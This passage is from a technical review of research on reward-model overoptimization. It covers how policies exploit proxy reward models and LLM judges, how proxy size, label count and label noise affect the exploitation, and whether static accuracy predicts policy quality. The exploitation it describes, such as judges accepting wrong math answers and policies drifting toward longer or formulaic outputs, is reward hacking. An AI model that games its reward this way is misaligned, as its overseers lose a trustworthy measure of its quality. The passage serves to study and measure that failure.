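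The smaller proxy had other advantages, since its training data included the gold model's written reasoning as well as its scores, and it used more computation on each response. The result doesn't contradict the trend Gao and colleagues found, because their proxies all had the same architecture and kind of training. But it does mean that parameter count is a poor guide for choosing between different kinds of proxies.

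Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the effect of size without a gold model. The policies answered school math problems, and an off-the-shelf language model estimated whether each answer was correct. Each problem had a known answer, so Wang could count how many wrong answers this judge accepted as training went on. Unlike the proxies in Gao and colleagues' work, the judges were not trained on a gold model's labels.

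Wang measured how much training raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. A value of 0 means the share did not rise, and 1 means the judge accepted every wrong answer. The table gives the average over training steps 101 to 150 for a policy with half a billion parameters.

| Judge family | Judge size (billions of parameters) | Fraction of the possible increase |
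|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Llama | 3 | 0.83 |
| Llama | 8 | 0.67 |
| OLMo | 1 | 0.99 |
| OLMo | 7 | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. The differences between families were just as large. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and far worse than the Qwen judge of the same size.

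The study was small, with 12 combinations of policy and judge and between two and four runs of each. It didn't produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the policies' accuracy on new problems never clearly improved, so there was no peak to locate. Policy size had no consistent effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy took longer than the smaller one to exploit the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached 0.5 on Wang's measure sooner, but there was no clear difference in when the two policies reached 0.3.

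## How do the number of labels and their noise change the outcome?

A developer who can't train a larger proxy might collect more labels instead. Gao and colleagues tested this by training proxies on different numbers of comparisons. For best-of-n, they tried every combination of proxy size and dataset size, and for reinforcement learning, they varied the data for one 12-million-parameter proxy. As they expected, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

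### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's labels, and optimizing against them improved the gold score only slightly. Above that number, all the proxies improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues found no substantial difference between larger and smaller proxy reward models in how many comparisons they needed before they began to improve. They added that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be peculiar to their set-up.

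A small dataset also means few training steps, so the proxies might have needed more steps rather than more comparisons. To check, the researchers trained some proxies on the same 2,000 comparisons four times and others on 8,000 distinct comparisons once, so that both groups took the same number of steps.

| Training data | Validation loss | Typical probability given to the gold model's choice |
|---|---|---|
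| None (pure guessing) | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 | 50.4% |
| The same 2,000, seen four times | 0.684 | 50.5% |
| 8,000 distinct comparisons, seen once | 0.655 | 52.0% |

The probabilities in the last column are exp(-loss). Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. The proxies were therefore limited by the number of distinct comparisons rather than the number of training steps. The researchers chose these dataset sizes because they lie on either side of the sharp improvement, so the test can't show whether repetition also fails to help at other sizes, for example with 50,000 comparisons.

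Above the threshold, the coefficients α and β, which set the rise and fall of the gold score, changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size. A developer therefore can't use them to predict how much another 50,000 labels would help.

### How much M comparisons can teach

Aouad and colleagues asked how high the gold score can get with a given number of comparisons and a given KL divergence from the initial policy. They did not examine α and β.

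They started from a simple model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Someone labels M comparisons between responses in the pool. The policy then has to pick a response, but each response in the pool is available to it only with probability p. If Δ is the average gain in gold score over the initial policy, and K is the largest KL divergence the policy may have, then

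Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The formula combines two limits, and the lower one applies. The first is the KL limit given earlier, σ√(2K), which would hold even for someone who knew every gold score. It follows from a general inequality. If two distributions are K nats apart, the average of any quantity f under one is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the other. Here f is t times the amount by which a response's gold score exceeds the mean. Under the initial policy, which doesn't depend on gold scores, the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) because the scores are normal. Dividing by t gives the earlier expression, K/t + tσ²/2.

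The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best available response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are available.

The last step is to limit the average score of the best candidate. Let Z be its gold score above the mean, or zero if no candidate scores above the mean. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × score above the mean) over all the candidates, because the sum includes the best one. The average of this total is at most (1 + 2pM)exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t, we find that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This has the same form as the KL limit, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the best choice of t gives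 a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Suppose p is 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter. The limit is then 4.17σ with 300,000 comparisons (2pM = 6,000), 4.69σ with 3 million, and 5.16σ with 30 million. The first tenfold increase raises the limit by about 12%, and the second by about 10%.

K may well matter, though. A gain of 4.17σ would require at least 8.7 nats. Best-of-8,192, the heaviest optimization Aouad and colleagues used, reaches only 8.0 nats, which limits the gain to 4.00σ regardless of the number of labels.

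Aouad and colleagues also constructed a method whose gain grows at the same rate as the upper limit. The method uses the M comparisons to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response available, or samples a few and picks the best of those if K is small. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. If p is 0.01, about eight of them are available, and the best of eight normal draws is on average about 1.4σ above the mean. That is a third of the upper limit, so the theory establishes how fast the gain can grow but leaves its size uncertain.

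### Fitting the peak

Aouad and colleagues tested whether gold scores follow the square root of log M in practice, using 1,000 training prompts drawn from questions people had asked chatbots on the site LMArena. About a third of the prompts were about programming. For each prompt, they sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and split them into 300 pairs. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled each pair by always choosing the response it scored higher.

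The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the largest gain in average gold score over the initial policy across all values of n.

They also tried their idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the 8,192 sampled responses by proxy score instead of training a policy. This method can only produce responses already sampled from the initial policy, and its KL divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. It is much closer to best-of-n than to a real training run, so its agreement with best-of-n is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

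For each setting, the researchers fitted four curves of the form a + b·f(M), with a and b free, to the peak gold scores of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak scores that each curve accounts for, in settings where the labels always matched the gold scores.

| Proxy size (billions of parameters) | Optimization method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
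|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 4 | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, the curve in √log M had an R² of 0.989 with both methods. These fits rule out gains proportional to M or √M, at least over this range. Each additional comparison helps less than the one before, and the benefit falls steeply.

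The evidence that √log M fits better than log M is much weaker. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the researchers' statistical test found no difference between the two (p = 1.000 after adjustment for multiple comparisons). With the larger proxies and exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better, though the gap in R² for the largest proxy was only 0.007.

The √log M and log M curves are hard to tell apart over this range. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the gap between them in that range is never more than about 4% of the total rise. They separate slowly after that. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add another 30% of the original rise under √log M and 37% under log M. A developer deciding whether to pay for more labels would hardly notice the difference, but the theory predicts only one of the curves.

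The tight fit for the smallest proxy also makes a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues observed unlikely. The researchers spaced the ten proxies evenly in √log M, so about three of them had 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and the smooth curve passes close to those as well. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the base models and the number of comparisons per prompt, and no one has tested which difference removed the threshold.

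### What else grew along with the comparisons

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Every update to the proxy's weights used the comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest dataset, with two prompts and 600 comparisons, allowed one update, and the largest, with 1,000 prompts, allowed 500. Because comparisons, prompts and updates all rose by the same factor of 500, the same curve would fit just as well if the improvement actually came from more varied prompts or longer training.

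The repetition test by Gao and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that training length was the cause, but it covered only the region around their threshold. Researchers could separate the effect of the number of comparisons from that of the number of prompts by spreading 30,000 comparisons over 100 prompts in one run and over 1,000 in another. This matters to anyone who collects labels, because 300 comparisons for one prompt and one comparison for each of 300 prompts may not be equally useful.

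The ten points on each curve are also not fully independent. The researchers added prompts in a fixed order, so each proxy's training data included all the prompts used for the previous ones, plus more. An unlucky choice of early prompts would affect every proxy.

The theoretical method for approaching the limit compares each response with hundreds of others, whereas in the experiment each response appears in exactly one comparison. Under the theory's assumptions, one could learn very little from that design. If a response is known only to have won its one comparison, its expected gold score is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the mean, and labeling more pairs of other responses doesn't change that. The test responses had not appeared in any comparison, so under the same assumptions there would be no basis for preferring one over another.

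The proxies improved anyway, because a language model can learn from one pair what good answers look like and apply that to other prompts. The theory leaves this out by treating gold scores as independent of each other. Aouad and colleagues call reward optimization "analogous" to choosing among independent normal draws. The analogy may be a good one, but the derivation doesn't explain why a proxy that generalizes should improve at the same rate as a method that can't.

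The theory doesn't explain overoptimization either. Its proxy scores each response by the expected gold score given all the labels, known as the posterior mean. A response with a proxy score of 2 therefore has a gold score of 2 on average. Likewise, the average proxy score of any policy that chooses responses using only the labels equals its expected gold score, so raising one raises the other by the same amount. Once the labels provide no more information, both scores stop rising, but neither falls.

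Trained proxies don't behave this way, as the falling gold scores in earlier experiments show. They overrate some responses, and optimization favors those responses. Aouad and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting only the peak of each curve, which they located with the gold model. A developer has no gold model to locate the peak with, and might do worse than the fitted curve predicts.

### Two ways to get a label wrong

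The labels in all these fits always matched the gold model's ranking. Human labelers are less consistent, so some researchers add noise by flipping a share of the labels. The simplest method flips every label with the same probability. The other common method draws each label with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so labels flip often for pairs with similar gold scores and rarely for pairs with very different scores.

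*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses score-dependent noise to imitate human annotators, based on psychological models in which people confuse options of similar value. Researchers can adjust the amount of noise by dividing the score difference by a temperature before applying the formula. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example of a pair that is labeled correctly 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 75% of the time at a temperature of 2. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a variant in which the labeler compares gold scores after a normally distributed error is added to each, which also makes mistakes most likely on close pairs.

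Two datasets can have the same share of flipped labels but very different mistakes. Suppose half the pairs have gold scores 0.2 apart and the other half have scores 3 apart. The table shows how often each method flips a label, and how much gold score a person would lose on average by choosing the response labeled as better.

| Gold score difference | Flipped, uniform noise | Flipped, Bradley-Terry noise | Score lost, uniform noise | Score lost, Bradley-Terry noise |
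|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 45% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 25% | 5% | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Both methods flip a quarter of the labels, but the uniform flips do more than three times as much harm as the other method. Nearly all of that harm comes from pairs in which one response is clearly better.

The two kinds of noise also affect the proxy's scores differently. When every label has a 25% chance of being wrong, the loss for any given pair is lowest if the proxy scores the two responses log 3, or about 1.1, apart. This is true whether the gold scores differ by 0.2 or by 3. No set of scores can achieve this for every pair, because if a scores 1.1 above b and b scores 1.1 above c, then a scores 2.2 above c. Training therefore produces a compromise, and the proxy's score differences are poor estimates of the gold model's.

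When labels are drawn with Bradley-Terry noise at a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest when the proxy's score differences equal the gold model's, and the proxy can match them for every pair at once. But the proxy needs many similar comparisons to learn how often labels flip, which may be why Gao and colleagues got noisier results when they drew labels this way.

Random flips of either kind can average out over a large dataset. With 25% uniform flips, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 50 percentage points instead of 100. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many observations, so 300,000 noisy labels would be about as informative as 75,000 clean ones. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, that would lower the limit on the gold score from 4.17σ to 3.82σ, or by 8%. If gains grow this slowly with M, a developer with plenty of labels shouldn't lose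 much to random noise, unless it harms the proxy in some other way.

### Scaling with Bradley-Terry noise

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula at a temperature of 1. They drew each label once and kept it fixed. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the gold model's ranking. The proxies started from the same weights and were trained on the same comparisons in the same order as before, so only the labels changed.

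With noisy labels, the peak gold scores still rose roughly with √log M, but the points lay further from the curve. Under best-of-n, the R² of the √log M fit for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy fell from 0.992 to 0.951, and plain log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, R² was 0.963 for √log M and 0.957 for log M. The researchers didn't run the largest proxy with noisy labels. R² measures only how well a curve fits, so these figures don't show how much the noise lowered the gold scores.

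Aouad and colleagues also proved that the gain can grow at the same rate with noisy labels as with exact ones. The proof again uses a set of responses in which every pair is compared, and ranks them by the share of comparisons each one wins. As the set grows, each response is compared with more others, so luck has less effect on its share. Eventually the method misranks only responses with nearly equal gold scores, and those mistakes barely reduce the gain.

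This reassurance applies to extremely large datasets. The proof bounds the gold score the policy can lose to misranking, but the bound shrinks very slowly. If the temperature is 1.5σ, which is roughly what a flip rate of 33.6% implies for normally distributed gold scores, the bound stays above σ until M reaches about 10³⁹. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy version of the law needs more comparisons before it applies, and suggest that this explains the looser fits. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the results at 300,000 comparisons, which are an empirical finding.

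### Flips that leave accuracy almost unchanged

Researchers have also flipped labels in existing preference datasets, without a gold model. Shen, Sharma and Qin did this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) with four public datasets and reward models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. The researchers concluded that performance was largely unaffected until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong.

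That conclusion is somewhat generous, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 90% of it would mean an accuracy of 63%, and the model would have lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

Shen and colleagues explain the remaining accuracy using the probabilities that reward models gave to the better response. As they flipped more labels, these probabilities moved toward 0.5 but usually stayed above it, and accuracy depends only on whether they are above 0.5. Scaling all scores down by the same factor would not affect best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it would make a KL penalty relatively stronger.

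But noise may do more than shrink the scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment that swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels in a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. One reward model's average score difference between the chosen and rejected response halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 32.6%. Again, accuracy didn't fall in proportion to the score difference.

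In the same experiment, noisier labels made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, though the paper uses different symbols for the two correlations, so they may not be strictly comparable. With half the labels swapped, the labels contain no information about quality, yet the reward model still ranked responses partly by length. A policy optimized against such a model would probably write needlessly long answers. Tests on ordinary responses can miss this kind of damage, which may appear only under optimization.

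### Random flips and overoptimization

Coste and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing a policy against proxy reward models trained on noisy labels. Their experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues but uses open models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open framework for simulating human feedback. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The gold model labeled one comparison for each of 46,000 prompts. They left one copy of these labels unchanged and flipped 25% in another, a rate based on typical disagreement between human annotators.

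They optimized the policy with up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, or with best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the initial policy. Generating and scoring that many responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

The noise made overoptimization easier to observe. To reproduce the best-of-n curves for different proxy and dataset sizes, Coste and colleagues used noisy labels because they had found the decline difficult to see without them at the values of n they could feasibly test. With randomly flipped labels, gold scores peaked and fell within that range. More data and larger proxies still helped, as in the original experiment. So the deliberately added noise slowed the early improvement and also caused some of the decline in these published curves.

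They mainly asked whether several proxies together are harder to exploit than one. They trained five proxies on identical data, each with a different random start and order of examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grew with the disagreement among the proxies. With the lowest score, a response scored well only if all five proxies rated it highly.

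Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with 25% of labels flipped. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty removed the decline in gold score in both cases. The plain average still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, because one proxy with a large enough error can pull the average up.

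The jump from 30% to 75% overstates how much more useful ensembles are with noisy labels. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's chosen response above the single proxy's. For the ensemble with the disagreement penalty, this rate was barely higher with noisy labels (58.2%) than with clean ones (57.2%). The single proxies trained on flipped labels probably started from lower scores, which would make the same absolute gain a larger percentage.

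Disagreement among the five proxies may help explain how label noise worsens the outcome. At the start of reinforcement learning, the proxies disagreed little if they had been trained on clean labels, but much more if 25% of the labels had been flipped, even though all five had learned from the same flipped labels. When the policy optimized their average score, the disagreement grew by a further factor of about 2.5, which suggests that the policy was moving toward responses that some proxies overrated. With the disagreement penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

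Coste and colleagues repeated the comparison with 35% of labels flipped, and the ensembles still did better than single proxies. They always flipped labels uniformly, so many of the errors fell on pairs with a clear winner. The 33.6% flip rate in Aouad and colleagues' experiment is higher than 25%, but the errors fell mostly on close pairs and may have done less harm. Nobody has yet tested whether both kinds of noise produce the same decline at the same flip rate, with the same proxies and gold model.

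## Does a proxy that agrees more with the gold model train a better policy?

A developer can improve a proxy by making it larger or by training it on more labels. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss (the average loss on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that were true, developers could choose between proxies by measuring their loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without training a policy against each one.

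The researchers checked this by plotting each proxy's validation loss against its gold score with best-of-1,000, and found only "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis. The gold score at a single n is also a limited measure of robustness, because two proxies could have the same gold score at n = 1,000 while one's score was still rising with n and the other's had begun to fall.

The hypothesis can't be true of all proxies, because doubling every score a proxy gives changes its loss but not the response that best-of-n picks. It could still hold among proxies trained in the same way, whose scores have similar scales.

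Static accuracy, which developers commonly use to evaluate reward models, doesn't have this problem. It is the share of comparisons in a fixed held-out set on which a reward model gives the reference label. In a synthetic experiment, the reference label is the gold model's label.

### What accuracy would predict if errors were random noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out how accuracy should relate to the results of optimization in the simplest case, the model of independent, normally distributed noise described earlier. If all averages are zero, responses with a proxy score of c have an average gold score of sc, where s is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from gold scores.

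They calculated the link between s and accuracy numerically, but a standard result gives it exactly. Two normal variables with means of zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The proxy labels a pair correctly when its score difference has the same sign as the gold model's, and the correlation between those differences is √s. If a is the accuracy, then

s = sin²(π(a - 1/2)).

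Responses with a proxy score of 3 would have an average gold score of 1.0 at 70% accuracy, 2.0 at 80%, and 2.7 at 90%.

In this model, two proxies with the same accuracy would train equally good policies, and a more accurate proxy would always train a better policy. Experiments that contradict either prediction therefore show that some errors do more harm than others.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

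Wen and colleagues tested this by training ten reward models on the same mixture of about 105,000 public comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. All ten started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each served as the gold model in turn, with the other nine as its proxies, which gives 90 pairs.

This differs from the usual design because the proxies don't learn from the gold model's labels, and the gold model may have learned from noisier labels than its proxy. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, so they aren't 90 independent tests.

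The researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models. They used its 2,733 distinct prompts to optimize a Llama policy against each reward model, with best-of-1,280 and with PPO. To score a proxy, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing against it by the gain from optimizing against the gold model itself. A value of 1 means that both raised the gold score by the same amount.

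More accurate proxies generally did better. The correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results, and choosing the most accurate one did not reliably give the best policy. For each gold model, the researchers ranked the policies by gold score and took 1 divided by the rank of the policy whose proxy had the highest accuracy. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 if that policy had always ranked second.

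The PPO figures are not very stable. With no KL penalty, the rank correlation is 0.61 in the main results but 0.48 in an appendix table for what appears to be the same setting.

Overoptimization also depended on which model served as gold. Gold scores hardly fell at high KL divergences when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when it was trained on labels with 15% flipped, they fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. Random noise alone can't produce such a decline, so these proxies must also have made other kinds of errors.

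In most of these experiments, the reward models differed only in how many of their labels were flipped. The researchers also used best-of-n to test reward models that differed in size or in the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted the results much worse when the amount of data varied than when the size did. This is evidence against the idea that size and data are interchangeable at equal accuracy, although the researchers suggest that the reward models may have been too similar to tell apart.

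### Proxies that reason and proxies that answer directly

Raychev and colleagues found a case in which the more accurate kind of proxy usually trained the worse policy. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the votes on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. They used it to label about 21,800 pairs of stories, then trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

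They trained two kinds of proxies at each size. Direct proxies write only a verdict and were trained to imitate the gold model's labels. Reasoning proxies write out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer whose verdict matched the gold model's. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

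The researchers optimized the policies with online direct preference optimization, or online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two new responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks one. The training algorithm then compares the policy with a frozen reference policy. Let Δ be the amount by which the logarithm of the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the reference policy, minus the same quantity for the rejected response. The loss is

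-log σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with βΔ as the score difference. Here β is a training setting, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' scaling curves. If the policy doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. With β = 0.02, the main setting in these experiments, the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.679, so training continues to push the two probabilities apart. A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the policy closer to the reference.

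The proxy judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs for which the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, they saved the policy's responses to a fixed set of prompts. The gold model compared these responses across policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison.

On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning proxies matched the gold model's labels more often than the direct proxies did at every size. The policies' peak gold ratings did not follow this pattern. In the table, a positive number means that the direct proxy's policy reached a higher peak than the reasoning proxy's policy.

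| Policy size (billions of parameters) | Proxy size (billions of parameters) | Lead with the direct proxy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | -35 | -134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | -32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | -67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Direct proxies trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those seven the whole interval for the lead is above zero. The average lead was 126 points, so the gold model would choose the direct proxy's policy about 67% of the time. Policies trained with direct proxies also lost fewer points after their peak, dropping an average of 60 by the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning proxies.

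Some of that loss was clear overoptimization. In a separate comparison of 4-billion-parameter models, with its own Elo ratings, the reasoning proxy's rating of its policy rose by 163 points between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell by 301.

### How far to trust the reversal

The two kinds of proxies differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that because GRPO rewarded only the final verdict, a proxy could learn reasoning that gives the right label on human-written stories but fails on a policy's stories.

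The gold model may also have been biased toward the direct proxies. Like them, it judges without reasoning and learned by imitation, and it comes from the same model family. If such models make the same mistakes on unfamiliar stories, a policy that exploits a direct proxy's mistakes would still get a high gold rating. The researchers raise a similar possibility, and a small follow-up audit with a different judge was inconclusive. In the setting where both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories written by the direct proxy's policy at its peak began with the same line, yet the gold model still rated that policy 135 points higher.

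Each setting also had only one training run. The intervals in the table come from resampling the gold model's verdicts, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Ratings could also change a lot within a run. One policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning model rose from 414 to 542 points in ten steps, about as much as the average lead in the table. Averaging the five best ratings from each run makes the comparison less sensitive to such jumps, and direct proxies still led in seven of the eight settings, by an average of 107 points.

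A second experiment compares proxies trained with the same method. The researchers saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy every 50 steps during its own training and used each version to train a policy. The proxy's accuracy rose throughout, from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. But the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300.

This result challenges static accuracy more directly, because the two versions differ only in how long they trained. But it is a single comparison between two policies, and the accuracy gap is small for a test with 1,000 story pairs, where each figure has a standard error of a little over one percentage point. The result shows that picking the most accurate version can be a mistake, but not how often it is.

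### Why equal error rates can produce different updates

Raychev and colleagues use a short calculation to explain how proxies with the same accuracy can train different policies. For one pair of responses, Δ is positive when the policy has moved toward the response the gold model prefers. The loss is -log σ(βΔ) if the proxy labels the pair correctly and -log σ(-βΔ) if it labels the pair wrongly.

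The gradient of the loss, written with the symbol ∇, determines how training changes the policy's weights. For the correct label it is -βσ(-βΔ)∇Δ, and for the wrong label it is βσ(βΔ)∇Δ. Since σ(x) and σ(-x) add up to 1, the wrong gradient minus the correct one is

β∇Δ.

Accuracy counts every wrong label equally, but a wrong label's effect on the policy depends on ∇Δ, which varies between pairs. If the two responses are nearly identical, changing the weights affects both probabilities in almost the same way, so ∇Δ is small and the wrong label has little effect.

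The direction of ∇Δ matters too. Suppose two proxies are each 80% accurate, mislabeling 20 pairs out of 100, and ∇Δ has a length of 1 for every pair. If the first proxy's mistakes are unrelated, their gradients partly cancel, and the sum has a length of about √20, or 4.5. If the second proxy mislabels pairs whenever the worse story is longer, its mistakes may all push the policy toward longer stories, and the sum could have a length close to 20. The second proxy would then distort the policy's training about four times as much as the first.

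Static accuracy is measured on held-out pairs of stories written by people, but during training the proxy judges stories written by a policy that keeps changing. Each proxy also affected which pairs the policy learned from, because the researchers discarded pairs for which the proxy's two verdicts cancelled out. They lacked the data to measure the gradients, so all of this remains a possible explanation for their results.

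### Proxies larger than the policy

In these experiments, proxy size predicted the policy's gold rating more reliably than proxy accuracy did, at least for direct proxies. Raychev and colleagues fitted the average of each run's five best gold ratings as a linear function of the logarithms of policy size and proxy size. Doubling proxy size was associated with a gain of 136 points for direct proxies and 116 for reasoning proxies, and doubling policy size with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively.

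The fit accounts for 95% of the variation in the ratings, but the researchers chose the formula after seeing the results, and it has six coefficients for only 16 runs. Each of the two kinds of proxies has its own coefficients, so there are effectively two fits, each with three coefficients and eight runs. In every run, either the policy or the proxy had 4 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the data whether a larger policy benefits more from a larger proxy.

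The gains continued when the proxy was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best gold ratings was 1,467 for a direct proxy of the same size, 1,513 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1,630 for one with 14 billion. That is about 90 points per doubling, less than the fitted 136. Increasing the proxy's size may help less once it is larger than the policy, but with one run for each size and a typical error of about 50 points in the fit, the difference could be due to chance. Reasoning proxies were less consistent, with ratings of 1,488 at 8 billion parameters and 1,437 at 14 billion.

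In these runs, the better way to split a fixed number of parameters between policy and proxy depended on the type of proxy. With direct proxies, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter proxy reached 1,645 points, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning proxies, the larger proxy and smaller policy did better, scoring 1,488 points compared with 1,402.

### Which comparisons to test on

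A static test may predict policy quality poorly because it compares the wrong responses. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted the outcome of best-of-n, while pairs of top and middling responses worked better for PPO. Wen and colleagues think PPO differs because it optimizes the policy harder and moves it toward responses with high gold scores, so the proxy's mistakes among those responses matter more.

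Using five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found much larger differences when they changed where the responses came from. They studied 14 public reward models on math problems, where they could check each policy's answers against the correct ones. They did not train these reward models on a gold model's labels, so the study tests static accuracy in general rather than agreement with a gold model.

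For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to both the reward model's scores and the share of correct answers. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the curve for correct answers. A value of 0 means the reward model's scores rose exactly in line with the share of correct answers.

Measuring overoptimization took more than 500,000 responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needed fewer and would predict the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with a similar aim in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Kim and colleagues compared 16 test designs, and the table shows five. R² is the share of the variation in overoptimization that a reward model's test score accounts for.

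| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | R², Mistral policy | R², Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
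| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

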